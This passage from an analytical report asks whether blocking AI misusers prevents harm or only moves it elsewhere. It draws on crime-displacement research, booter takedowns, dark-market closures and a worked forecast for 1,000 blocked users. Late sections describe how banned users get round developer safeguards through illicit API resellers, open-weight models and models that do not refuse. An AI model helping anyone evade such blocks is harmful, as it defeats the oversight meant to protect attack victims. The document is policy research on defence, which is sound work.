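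With the cheapest attacks Majumdar and Chavan tested, the defender did best by putting all the extra money into repair. The table compares this with a benchmark in which the defender can improve only discovery. Figures the paper does not report directly come from the model's formulas.

| Quantity | Repair speed fixed | Defender chooses both |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 1.39 | 1 |
| Repair rate | 1 | 2.40 |
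| Chance of compromise | 79% | 73% |
| Average length of a compromise | 1 | 0.42 |
| Expected compromise time | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Extra spending on defence | 0.23 | 1.68 |
| Total cost to the defender, including losses | 6.57 | 4.10 |

Compromises are only slightly less likely to happen, but they end sooner, so total cost falls by 38 percent even though the defender spends about seven times as much on extra protection. Improving discovery alone achieves almost nothing here, since a defender who spent nothing extra would still face a total cost of about 6.59.

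These figures are in arbitrary units, and Majumdar and Chavan chose the parameters for illustration, without fitting them to real attacks. They assume the attacker knows the defences and responds in the most profitable way, and that repairs work. They also assume the attacker's gain and the defender's loss both grow steadily while the compromise lasts. If most of the damage happened in the first hour, the model would overestimate the value of faster repair.

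The experiment also makes attacks cheaper without making defence cheaper, though AI may lower defenders' cost of finding flaws too. In this scenario, if that cost fell to about a fifth of the assumed level, the defender would do best to deter the attack completely, spending heavily on finding flaws as well as repairing them.

### Delaying and recalling bank transfers

Defenders have a chance to recover a bank transfer before the fraudster can spend the money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual account of online crime complaints, covers criminals' use of AI for the first time. It counts more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That is about $40,000 per complaint, so recovering the money would affect the profit from such frauds far more than saving a few dollars on model fees. The true total may be higher,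 as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes, and victims may not know that a fraudster used AI.

The FBI works with banks and foreign partners to freeze fraudulent transfers, a process it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025 it froze hundreds of millions of dollars across all types of fraud. A freeze helps only if it happens before the money is transferred again, which is the main argument for delaying suspicious payments.

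Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that banks can use the time to contact the customer or others involved. The rule targets "authorised push payment" fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money. A cloned voice or a convincing AI-written message could make this kind of fraud easier.

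Official reviews cover the expected benefits more than the results. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment RPC opinion* (2024) found the government's case for the rule sufficient but said the monitoring and evaluation plan could be stronger. The opinion appeared a week before the rule took effect, so it could judge only forecasts. According to the FCA's *FG24/6* (2024), many respondents to the regulator's consultation also asked how it would evaluate the change.

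In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) invited comments on a one-hour delay for account-to-account transfers above 10,000 rupees (about $108), whether or not they look suspicious. The payer could cancel during that hour. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) describes the delay as applying to new recipients, and Electronic Payments International reports that payments to merchants would be exempt.

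Figures in Rediff's *RBI Suggests Lagged Credit and 'Kill Switch' to Fight Payment Fraud* (2026) imply an average loss of about 82,000 rupees per reported fraud in 2025, eight times the proposed threshold for delaying transfers. A fraudster could avoid the delay by keeping each transfer below the threshold, but would then collect at most $108 at a time.

By November, the central bank had drafted rules to take effect in 2027. The rules would let customers choose a trusted person to approve transfers within an hour and would require banks to offer an emergency stop switch, according to a Hindi-language news report by Jagran (2026).

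### The burden on honest payments

Suppose a bank handles a million transfers, 100 of them frauds worth $1,000 each, and a delay stops half of the frauds it applies to. The bank can delay every transfer or only those its detector flags as suspicious, which are 60 percent of frauds and 1 percent of honest transfers.

| Rule | Honest transfers delayed | Frauds stopped | Honest delays per fraud stopped |
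|---|---|---|---|
| Delay every transfer | 999,900 | 50 | About 20,000 |
| Delay suspicious transfers | About 10,000 | 30 | About 330 |

Delaying every transfer prevents $50,000 of fraud, so it's worthwhile only if delaying an honest transfer costs less than 5 cents. Delaying only suspicious transfers prevents $30,000 and is worthwhile up to a cost of $3 per honest transfer delayed. An hour's wait to repay a friend may cost less than $3, but a three-day hold on wages or on the payment for a house could cost far more. The British rule lets the bank decide whether to delay a payment, and the FCA's *GC24/5* (2024) lists minimising the effect on legitimate payments as one of the policy's aims.

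### Attackers who do not want money

A defender can reduce what an intelligence service gains from stealing documents by storing fewer of them, limiting what each login can open and removing intruders sooner. Early removal matters most when the spies want to keep watching, since it can't recover documents they have already copied. Closing bank accounts and recalling transfers won't discourage a service that wants documents.

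A saboteur's reward may depend on how long the disruption lasts. An organisation that can restore its systems in an hour is therefore a less rewarding target than one that needs a month, although even an hour's outage at a hospital could be dangerous.

An attacker who wants to kill people has achieved that aim once an attack succeeds, and no later measure can undo it. Defenders therefore have to prevent the attack from succeeding, for example by restricting access to dangerous materials and to the AI capabilities that would help someone use them.

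## What displacement studies found

Criminologists have looked for displacement for decades, mostly in street crime.

The best-known review is Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. Of more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Many included several checks, for example of neighbouring streets and of other offences, for a total of 574. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence from each check was "consistent with" either effect. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks and of diffusion in 27 percent.

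The Center also gives a breakdown by type, which covers 572 of the checks:

| Type | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These are percentages of checks, and a check that found five displaced burglaries counts as much as one that found 500. The review therefore does not show that 26 percent of blocked crimes reappear.

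The overall tie between displacement and diffusion also depends on the spatial checks. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. Someone blocked by an AI company is more likely to change tools, methods or targets than location, so the lower rows are probably the better guide to AI misuse. But they rest on less evidence, with only 49 checks for tactical displacement and 31 for temporal.

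Guerette and Bowers tested whether displacement cancelled the gains by comparing crime in the protected area with crime nearby, using 13 studies with enough data. When crime did move nearby, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so prevention still reduced crime overall.

Clarke summarises the review by counting evaluations instead of checks. He reports that 68 of the 102 evaluations found no displacement, 39 found diffusion, and displacement was never complete. According to the Center, most of the evaluations did not allow a comparison between crimes displaced and crimes prevented, so the last claim is less secure than it sounds.

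### Earlier and later reviews

Two reviews from the 1990s had already suggested that displacement was limited. According to the Center, John Eck found little or no displacement in 91 percent of 33 studies, and René Hesseling found none in 40 percent of 55.

*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot, concludes that displacement was not common there either. In an evaluation of a British neighbourhood renewal programme, the crime reduction spread to 23 percent of the 383 surrounding zones, crime moved into 2 percent, and neither happened in the rest. Braga (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, combined 59 tests of police efforts to reduce disorder and found that the fall in crime spread to surrounding areas.

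Few researchers have designed studies to detect displacement. One such study is *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2026, first published in 2006), which examined police crackdowns on drug dealing and prostitution in Jersey City. The researchers observed nearby streets, interviewed offenders, and found little displacement and a clear diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell in nearby areas the police had not targeted. Some offenders said they would not move because other offenders controlled the alternative areas.

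CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some, compared with a third in Guerette and Bowers's review. The two reviews include different kinds of measures, so the difference doesn't show that displacement has become more common.

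CREST nevertheless concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion found it. That comparison is weak because fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers may have been more likely to look for diffusion where they already suspected it.

The review also counts a change of offender as displacement. After the port of Rotterdam improved its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or supplying information and access cards. Vetted access to AI models could create a similar incentive to recruit someone who is already approved.

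### Household gas and motorcycle helmets

One of the strongest tests of displacement comes from a change that was not meant to prevent suicide. To save money, gas suppliers in England and Wales changed how they produced household gas, which gradually made it nontoxic. Clarke reports that suicides fell by 35 percent between 1958 and 1977. Suicides involving household gas made up half the total at the start and had almost disappeared by the end, falling year by year as the gas became less toxic.

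If gas suicides, which were half of the total, disappeared and the total fell by 35 percent, suicides by other means must have increased by about 15 percent of the original total. Some people may have turned to another method, but population growth and other pressures could also have contributed. Even if displacement explained the whole increase, it would have offset less than a third of the fall in gas deaths. Clarke attributes the limited displacement to the alternatives being more difficult, painful or distasteful. The case is important because many people had assumed that no change in circumstances could prevent suicide.

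Helmet laws unexpectedly reduced motorcycle theft. A thief who takes a motorcycle on impulse seldom has a helmet, and riding without one attracts attention once the law requires it. In London, thefts fell 24 percent, from 5,280 in the year before the 1973 law to 3,997 in the year after, according to *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989). The London researchers didn't check whether the thieves had turned to something else.

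Germany's more detailed records allowed such a check. Helmet laws introduced there in 1976 and 1978 carried no penalty and had no visible effect on theft. After on-the-spot fines began in 1980, the theft rate fell by more than 60 percent in six years. Mayhew and colleagues reasoned that a joyrider or someone stranded late at night would most likely take a car or a bicycle instead, so they compared the three:

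| Vehicle stolen | Change in yearly thefts, 1980 to 1986 |
|---|---|
| Motorcycles and mopeds | About 100,000 fewer |
| Cars | About 6,000 more |
| Bicycles | Over 50,000 fewer |

Car thefts had risen by a similar amount in the years before the fines, so even those 6,000 may not be displacement. The bicycle figures are harder to interpret because thefts rose sharply in 1981 and 1982, by more than displacement could explain, and later fell, perhaps partly because insurance changes gave owners less reason to report them. All other forms of theft rose by 21 percent, so a general decline in stealing can't explain the result.

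Helmet laws probably had little effect on professional thieves, who could bring a helmet. The size of the fall in thefts suggests that most motorcycle thieves in Germany were not professionals.

### Steering locks and engine immobilisers

Displacement can depend heavily on coverage, as steering locks show. Germany required them on new vehicles from July 1961 and gave owners of existing vehicles a year to fit them. British manufacturers agreed to fit them only to new cars, and all new cars had them from 1971.

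*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes how car theft in Britain changed after steering column locks were introduced on new cars. In a British sample, new cars' share of thefts fell from 20.9 percent in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973. Over the same period, the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and national vehicle thefts rose by 42 percent. Only 37 percent of London's cars had the locks by 1973, so thieves could still find many cars without them. But displacement may not explain the whole increase in risk to older cars, since the UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* notes that thefts had been rising since the 1960s.

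In Germany, vehicle thefts were 20 percent lower in 1963 than in 1960. Earlier research had put the fall in car thefts at 63 percent, but Webb found that only the 1960 figure included motorcycles. The immediate effect on cars alone is therefore unknown. Vehicle thefts had returned to their old level by 1970, though the risk to each vehicle was lower because there were many more vehicles.

Even Germany's broader rule left thieves an alternative, because it exempted slow mopeds and a steering lock is easier to break on a motorcycle than in a car. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70 percent of stolen vehicles. Webb considers this consistent with thieves switching from cars to mopeds, but found no sign that they switched back after the helmet fines.

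The evidence on engine immobilisers is more precise. The European Union required them in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers adopted them model by model in the years before. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this staggered adoption to study thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. It controlled for each car's model and age and the year of the theft, so it didn't simply compare new cars with old ones.

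An immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by an estimated 72 percent. The risk to older cars without one rose by about 26 percent, although this estimate was imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46 percent. This is only approximate, because a 26 percent rise adds fewer thefts when few unprotected cars remain.

*The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the published version of the study, reports a net reduction of 40 percent. Preventing one theft required 34 immobilisers at €50 each, for a total cost of €1,700. The benefit is still large after accounting for displacement, but a study that looked only at protected cars would have exaggerated it.

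Thefts seemed to shift less to the last cars built without immobilisers than to older ones. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that thieves may have had trouble telling these last cars from protected ones, though the data were too limited to be sure. If so, uncertainty about which targets are protected can benefit some unprotected targets.

American evidence supports the same main effect. In *The Great American Car Crime Decline*, Farrell (2025) found that thefts of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80 percent relative to a matched control group. Thefts of new, secure vehicles fell before thefts of older ones, and the national rate fell gradually as secure vehicles replaced the rest.

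### Why partial coverage invites displacement

When a measure protects only some cars, a blocked thief can switch to an almost identical target. An older car on the same street provides the same transport and requires the same skills, whereas a thief who switches to burglary has to learn a different crime and face different risks.

Displacement harms the owners of unprotected cars. Suppose that without locks, there would be 200 thefts a year among 10,000 cars, spread evenly. A lock blocks 70 percent of thefts of the cars that have it, and a third of the blocked thieves steal an unprotected car instead.

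| Cars with locks | Thefts of cars with locks | Thefts of other cars | Total thefts | Risk to each unprotected car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 | 2% |
| Half | 30 | 123 | 153 | 2.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 54 | 62 | 116 | 6.2% |

Total thefts fall as coverage increases, but the risk to each remaining unprotected car triples. In practice, a smaller share of thieves might switch when unprotected cars become hard to find, which would limit that increase. Full coverage leaves thieves no unprotected cars to switch to, though they may still turn to another kind of vehicle, as some apparently did in Germany.

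The same arithmetic applies to organisations that are slow to protect themselves against AI-assisted attacks. An evaluation that counts only attacks on protected customers would miss the extra attacks on everyone else.

### What predicts displacement

The Center names three main influences on whether displacement occurs: the offender's motivation, their familiarity with alternatives, and the opportunities available.

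Career criminals and people with an addiction are more likely than casual offenders to look for another opportunity when one is blocked. Someone who occasionally steals from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one after the local store improves its security. Offenders who want money tend to look for crimes that pay similarly, while those acting out of emotion are less likely to continue once the situation changes.

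Motivation can be weaker than it appears. After street closures and intensive policing disrupted a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had taken up the trade because it was an easy way to make money, so they gave it up when it became harder.

Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, which limits displacement. When they do move, they usually stay close to where they live, work or have offended before, so displacement becomes less likely with distance, a pattern criminologists call "familiarity decay". Even determined offenders need time to explore a new area or learn a new method, so a measure can reduce crime for a while before displacement begins.

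An alternative also has to serve the offender's purpose. Mayhew and colleagues expect the most displacement when another offence would do so without much more risk or effort. The cases broadly fit this expectation:

| Measure | Nearest alternative | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering locks on new British cars | Older cars without locks | Risk to older cars nearly doubled |
| Action against muggings in the New York subway | Robbery on the street | Street robberies increased |
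| Helmet fines in Germany | Cars and bicycles | Little sign of displacement |
| Better security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles | Bank robbery and other robberies | No evidence of displacement |

The alternatives to Swedish cheque fraud and American phone cloning required different skills or more work per offence, which may explain why studies observed no displacement from either crime.

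These predictors are useful but not well tested. Researchers have mostly used them to explain results they already had, and it is easy to decide afterwards that an alternative was too different or that offenders were not very motivated. In a fairer test, researchers would rank the likely alternatives before the measure begins. Mayhew and colleagues came close by choosing the two crimes they checked based on why people steal motorcycles.

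Familiarity should matter in AI misuse too. Someone who already runs an open-weight model could switch to it the same day, while someone who has used only a commercial chatbot would have more to learn first.

### The OxyContin reformulation

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin, its addictive prescription painkiller, with a version that was harder to abuse. Many people who misused the old version already knew that heroin was a cheap alternative.

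*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), by the economists Evans, Lieber and Power, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in the month of the reformulation and that heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths rose more in areas where people had previously had more access to heroin and opioids. The economists estimated that each opioid death the reformulation prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

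This is complete displacement as measured by deaths. People also moved from a drug made to a known dose to one sold by illegal dealers. Evans and colleagues conclude that the benefits of such reformulations are "easily undone when readily available substitutes exist".

Annual heroin deaths rose from 3,036 in 2010 to 12,989 in 2015, according to The Outline's *More people are dying of heroin overdoses*. The increase can't all be attributed to the reformulation, because other things changed over those five years. The Outline also mentions a government crackdown on opioids, which could have pushed people towards heroin in the same areas, so the regional comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

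Another dispute concerns OxyContin's competitors. Other prescription opioids, such as Opana ER, were close substitutes, and an analysis that omits them may attribute too much to OxyContin. Some people probably switched to those products instead of heroin, or before moving on to heroin. This weakens confidence in the exact one-for-one figure more than in the general finding, since the timing and the regional pattern both suggest substantial substitution.

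All three predictors pointed towards displacement. Addiction gave users a strong motive, many knew about heroin, and it served the same purpose at a low price. Someone forecasting the effect in 2010 could have identified heroin as the main risk without any outcome data. The reformulation might still have prevented some people from starting to misuse OxyContin, though that benefit could take longer to appear in the number of deaths.

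### What the studies could have missed

Nearly half of the checks for displacement in Guerette and Bowers's review concerned location, and most research on spatial displacement looks at the area immediately around the protected one. That is a sensible place to start, given familiarity decay, but an offender who moves to another city, or from burglary to online fraud, doesn't appear in the data. The Center warns that published findings may understate displacement for this reason, and because offenders may turn to crimes that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting.

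Displacement is also harder to detect when it is spread out. Suppose a measure prevents 100 burglaries in one area, but 50 others happen elsewhere as a result. If all 50 happen in a neighbouring district that normally has 100 burglaries a year, the increase is 50 percent and easy to detect. If they are scattered across a city that normally has 10,000, the increase is half a percent, which is less than the usual variation from year to year. The same number of people are burgled in both cases, but an evaluator would probably report displacement only in the first.

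A study can therefore miss displacement that did happen. The reviews count a check that had little chance of detecting displacement as one that found none. A reviewer could also record a rise in crime near a protected area as consistent with displacement when the rise had unrelated causes. CREST notes that many studies were not randomised, which makes it hard to tell whether the measure caused the changes nearby.

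Short studies can miss a delayed response. In Liverpool, 3,178 lockable gates across alleys behind houses saved £1.86 in burglary costs for every pound spent in the first year, according to Clarke, and burglaries also fell in nearby streets. Burglars in one gated area later changed how they entered houses, but burglaries there still fell substantially. Car thieves took much longer to adapt to immobilisers, needing about ten years to find a way to disable them, according to van Ours and Vollaard. They report that the method required enough preparation and technical knowledge to remain an obstacle for occasional offenders.

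## Forecasting where blocked AI misusers go

An offender blocked online can often find another service within minutes, so the results of police action against online crime are a better guide to what banned AI users will do than studies of street crime.

### Attack-for-hire services

A "booter" is a website that, for a fee, floods another website or a person's home connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and using the service takes almost no technical skill. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like users of a hosted AI model, booter customers rely on someone else's skill and need the service to stay online.

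*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) took its attack data from decoy servers that booters tried to use and from the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. It compared weekly attacks with the number expected from the season and the long-term trend. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and more data to study a larger police campaign that began in December 2022.

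| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No significant fall | None |

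The longest effect came from closing a place where customers found and compared booters, although the booters kept running. Removing one large supplier had a much shorter effect. The durations are approximate because both teams chose the start and end of each effect partly to fit the data. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper bound.

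Of the 48 booters seized that month, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, including nine that police had already seized once. The operators who stayed in business after the first wave were evidently more committed, and they had learned to replace a web address quickly.

Customers were slower to return. The sites that came back after the first wave had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers may have moved to new booters or other methods. A forecast based only on visits would have wrongly predicted a lasting collapse in attacks.

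Many customers already knew where else to go. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also tried at least one other seized site. After the 2018 seizures, one surviving booter ended up with about 60 percent of the market. Smaller booters sometimes broke down under the load of new customers, which limited displacement for a while.

Displacement can also go unmeasured. From March 2019, the decoy servers showed little growth in attacks while the booters' own totals kept rising. Collier and colleagues believe that booters had switched to a type of attack that the decoys could not record.

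A small inconvenience can put off a large share of one service's customers. When vDOS, a large booter, could no longer take PayPal, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the other 89 percent may have switched to a booter that still accepted PayPal instead of giving up.

### Warning adverts

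From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept growing. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think the adverts discouraged new users, many of whom believed that using a booter was legal.

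Later campaigns did not repeat this success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries, comparing attacks there with attacks in similar countries without adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent during Portugal's campaign and rose by 30 percent during one in the Netherlands. Seven tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

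During the original campaign, British police also visited suspected users at home and ran workshops, which may explain some of the campaign's apparent success. The later studies could have missed a real effect, because adverts shown in one country reach only attackers who live there. In one booter's records, fewer than half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

An AI company could show a similar warning to users who seem unsure whether a request breaks the law. The company should not count on the warning to reduce misuse by much or to influence people who already know they are committing a crime.

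### Dark web markets and chip cards

Dark web markets are anonymous online marketplaces, mostly for drugs. In July 2017, the FBI shut down AlphaBay, the largest, without announcing it. Many users moved to a rival, Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days before closing it.

*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined who then joined Dream Market, which became the new market leader. Registrations on its forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. Of the 220 sellers who registered in July and August, 131 had previously sold on AlphaBay, Hansa or both, and two-thirds of those kept both their username and their encryption key. The other 89 had no traceable history, so they were either newcomers or people who had abandoned an old identity and the reputation that brought them customers.

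Only 2 percent of the new sellers could be traced to Hansa alone. Van Wegberg and Verburgh take this as a sign that the police takeover frightened sellers into starting again under new names. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have appeared anyway. The study can't show how many sellers quit, because sellers didn't have to register on the forum and some may already have had accounts there.

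Police ran decoy booters for a similar reason. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the decoys served to undermine trust in the whole market, because customers could no longer be sure who ran the next site they tried. If AI misusers suspected that some illicit resellers worked with the police, they would have less reason to switch to a reseller.

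Researchers disagree about how much these closures reduced the drug trade. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, found that many dealers retired after a large police operation in 2014, but prices did not rise and the effect was limited in time and scope. According to CityNews, an Australian study found that closures moved sellers and buyers elsewhere but also made the drugs it covered scarcer and more expensive.

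People who use these markets are accustomed to moving. Vice cites a 2018 European study of more than 100 markets in which overt police action accounted for only about 10 percent of closures. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* reports that sellers' earlier movements between markets predicted where they went after a police operation. A company planning a new restriction can apply this by checking which other AI models its known misusers already use.

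Chip cards block one way of using a stolen asset and leave another open. The chip makes a copied card hard to use in a shop, but it does nothing when a buyer types the card number into a website. Britain adopted chip cards in the mid-2000s and the United States about a decade later. In both, fraud with copied cards in shops fell while fraud in online and telephone purchases grew. Some of that growth would have happened anyway because online shopping was expanding. But fraudsters could use much the same stolen data online for a similar reward, so online purchases were the obvious place to expect displacement.

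### Where a blocked AI user can go

A blocked user has five main options:

| Option | Quality | Price | Risk to the user | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's hosted model | Often similar, but with its own safeguards | Similar or lower | Logging and another ban | Almost none |
| Illicit reseller | The same model, if the seller is honest | Set by the seller | Fraud by the seller, or sudden loss of access | Finding a seller |
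| Open-weight model | Behind on the hardest tasks, good enough for many others | Hardware or a rented server | No developer keeping logs | Setting it up |
| Older tools | Good enough for familiar attacks | Often free | Depends on the tool | High for a beginner |
| Giving up | None | None | None | None |

The usual predictors of displacement are motivation, familiarity and available opportunities. A casual user who has only used chatbots will probably try another one or stop. Someone who makes a living from fraud has a reason to learn a different system and may already be running one. Both have plenty of opportunities, which is the main reason to expect more displacement than in most street crime.

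Blocked attackers will probably keep the same goals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A forecaster can therefore rank a blocked attacker's alternatives by how well they serve the attacker's existing goals.

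DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on CyberChainBench showed that hosted alternatives can be both cheap and capable, so a fraudster banned by OpenAI could save money by switching, provided the other company's safeguards don't block the work.

Illicit resellers sell access to the blocked model itself, so the user gives up little or no quality. The model's developer can still log the use and ban the reseller's accounts, so this displacement is less harmful than a move to running a model on a private machine. Resellers' prices would show how hard access is to get, as prices for phone-verified accounts do.

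The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated a lag of a year or less for models small enough to run on a home computer, so larger ones should have a shorter lag. For exploiting known software flaws, the lag may be only months, since the system running GLM-5.3 exploited more of the ExploitGym flaws than GPT-5.5 did. The system's parallel agents may account for some of that lead, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

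The lag can be negative for a user blocked by safeguards, because a weaker model that doesn't refuse may help them more, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A forecast should therefore compare the alternative with the help the commercial model would have given the attacker, not with that model's score on an ability test.

### Britain's November 2026 warning

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), is about software that directs AI agents through an attack. Security teams originally built such software for authorised tests of their own defences.

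*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the attackers' low costs largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which programs use a model.) The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people. They were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold for further activity.

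The rise appears to be recent. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable increase in attacks.

One would expect blocked users to turn to open-weight models and resellers, so the warning is consistent with displacement. It also shows that these substitutes are good enough for attacks on known weaknesses. But the NCSC does not say that the attackers had previously used commercial accounts or been blocked. Some may have chosen an open-weight model from the start because it was cheap. Others may be newcomers attracted by ready-made software, who would have appeared even without company restrictions.

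The agency also gives no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown. Noisy attacks are easier for victims to notice and report, which could make AI-assisted attacks look like a larger share of the total than they are. Attackers do buy resold access to closed models, even though the reseller might cheat them. This suggests that closed models are still better at some of the work, or that stolen access costs less than running an open-weight model.

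### A forecast for 1,000 blocked users

Suppose a new commercial model makes a certain attack possible for the first time, and its developer blocks 1,000 people who would have misused it. The table divides them into three groups and shows what each does over the following year.

| Group | Users | Attacks per user per month if not blocked | Give up | Wait for an open-weight model | Go to a reseller at once |
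|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 700 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Profit-seeking | 250 | 5 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Determined | 50 | 10 | 0% | 60% | 40% |

These numbers are assumptions. The 10 percent of casual users assumed to persist is close to the 11 percent of vDOS customers who switched to Bitcoin, but no comparable evidence supports the other shares. The forecast also assumes that older tools and other companies' models cannot carry out the attack, and that an attacker who switches is as productive as before.

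Without the block, the 1,000 users would carry out 2,450 attacks a month, or 29,400 in the year. Someone who gives up carries out none of their attacks, while someone who waits loses only the months before an open-weight model catches up. For each group:

attacks prevented = users × attacks per month × (share who give up × 12 + share who wait × lag in months)

For profit-seeking users and a six-month lag, this is 250 × 5 × (0.3 × 12 + 0.6 × 6), or 9,000 attacks.

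Blocking users also has a drawback, because the developer can no longer monitor them. Suppose that if the developer had let all 1,000 in, its monitoring would have stopped 30 percent of their attacks, or 8,820. The last column subtracts these 8,820 attacks to give the net benefit of blocking.

| Open-weight lag | Casual | Profit-seeking | Determined | Total prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
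| 12 months | 8,400 | 13,500 | 3,600 | 25,500 (87%) | 16,680 |
| 6 months | 7,980 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 18,780 (64%) | 9,960 |
| 3 months | 7,770 | 6,750 | 900 | 15,420 (52%) | 6,600 |
| None | 7,560 | 4,500 | 0 | 12,060 (41%) | 3,240 |

As the lag shrinks from 12 months to three, the net benefit falls by 60 percent. Almost all of the loss comes from the profit-seeking and determined groups, because most casual users give up however long the lag is. With no lag, the block prevents no attacks by determined users, and monitoring would be better than the block if it could stop more than 41 percent of attacks.

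The results depend heavily on two of the assumptions. If easier software raised the share of casual users who wait for an open-weight model from a tenth to half, the block would prevent 44 percent of attacks at a three-month lag instead of 52 percent. Automation could matter more. If it let each of the 50 determined users carry out 100 attacks a month instead of 10, they would account for most of the harm, and the block would prevent only 28 percent of attacks at the same lag.

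The forecast may also underestimate how many attempts attackers will make when they return. If the price of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year, an attack postponed for six months will cost only a third to a half as much in model use. Attackers who waited could then afford more attempts than they had planned.

### Whether restrictions only move misuse

The booter cases partly support the view that restrictions merely move misuse. Police seized half of the working booters at once, and attacks recovered in about six weeks. Five months later, police seized 11 more, with no clear effect. Open-weight models are even harder to remove than booters. The NCSC's warning suggests that those attackers can do a lot of damage with what is already available.

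In the same cases, restrictions also drove some people out. Nearly half of the booters seized in the first wave never came back, and at least one operator began looking for legitimate programming work. Vu and colleagues found that forum members were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. They argue that turning a mass-market crime into one for skilled individuals would be a success even if committed attackers remain.

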